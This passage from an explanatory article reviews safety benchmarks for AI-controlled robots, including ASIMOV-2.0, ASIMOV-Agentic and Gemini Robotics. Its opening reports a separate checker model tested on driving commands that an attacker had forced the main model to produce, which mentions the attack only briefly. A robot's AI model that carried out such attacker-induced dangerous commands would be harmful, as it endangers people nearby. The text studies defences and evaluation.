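They also propose a separate "safety brain" that would check commands from the robot's main model before the robot carried them out. They did not build the whole system, but they tested the check on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already made the main model produce a dangerous command. With Asimov's laws, including the Zeroth, the checker caught five of the seven commands (71.4%), and after five rounds of amendments it caught all seven. A checker with no constitution also caught all seven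 when instructed to reason step by step and to ignore claims that the situation was unreal, so in this small test having a separate check mattered more than the rules it used.

### Harder tests and newer robots

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which added videos and the physical limits of particular robots. They tested the main models of September 2025. On written scenes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The models did worse at judging how an action would change the risk, where the best score was 74%. They also did worse on video, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

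In another test, the models had to name the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury in a video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from those of human raters by 0.75 seconds on average. Factory engineers assume that people walk at 1.6 metres a second, and at that speed a person walks 1.2 metres in 0.75 seconds.

The test of physical limits reveals the most about written rules. A robot might be told, for example, that it can lift 10 kilograms with one arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20, and may not lift anything heavier. The model is given a picture of various objects and has to point to those the robot may lift. These rules are precise, yet the models broke them in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Better wording would not have helped, because the models interpreted the rules correctly but could not reliably tell from a picture what an object weighs or how a gripper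 would hold it.

More time to reason helped, as did training on worked examples of such reasoning. But the smaller models, which are the most likely to run on a robot, generally scored lower. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the report on a set of Google DeepMind robot models, adopted ASIMOV-2.0 and described a layered approach, in which a model reasons about safety and separate low-level systems handle hazards such as collisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier.

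*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the next generation of models on 30 July 2026. These models can control an entire humanoid, and they came with a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. The benchmark measures whether the model that plans a robot's work refuses unsafe tool calls (requests for another program to act), predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a human for help when it is unsure. Asking for help might have protected the sister in the room with the dressing robot, whose rules gave it no reason to ask. The announcement gives no benchmark scores, so it is evidence of what the developers now test, but not of how well the robots perform.

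Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claims that the planning model has become significantly better at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It also reports that the model stopped a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work only once the area was clear.

The company that makes the robots' models also produced all these tests. In the 2025 work, Google's models wrote the questions, and a Google model answered them in the main comparisons. People supplied the correct answers, which is an important safeguard, but the researchers then removed many of the cases on which people disagreed. That makes sense for scoring a test, but it means that high scores show agreement on clear cases, and a hospital can learn little from them about disputed ones, such as whether to let an older woman take a steep walk.

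Outside researchers have also pointed out that a correct answer does not guarantee a safe movement. A model may correctly answer that a robot should not hand hot coffee to a child and still misjudge how close the child is. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, calls question-based tests a useful but limited guide. It adds that resetting a simulation after a failure does not show that a machine could recover from one. *ARC* (2026), which proposes its own scheme for certifying robots, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model without establishing what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

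Factories already use laser scanners to stop a machine when somebody comes near. The planning model would be more useful for tasks a scanner can't do, such as working out whether the person has come to collect something, needs help or is only passing through.
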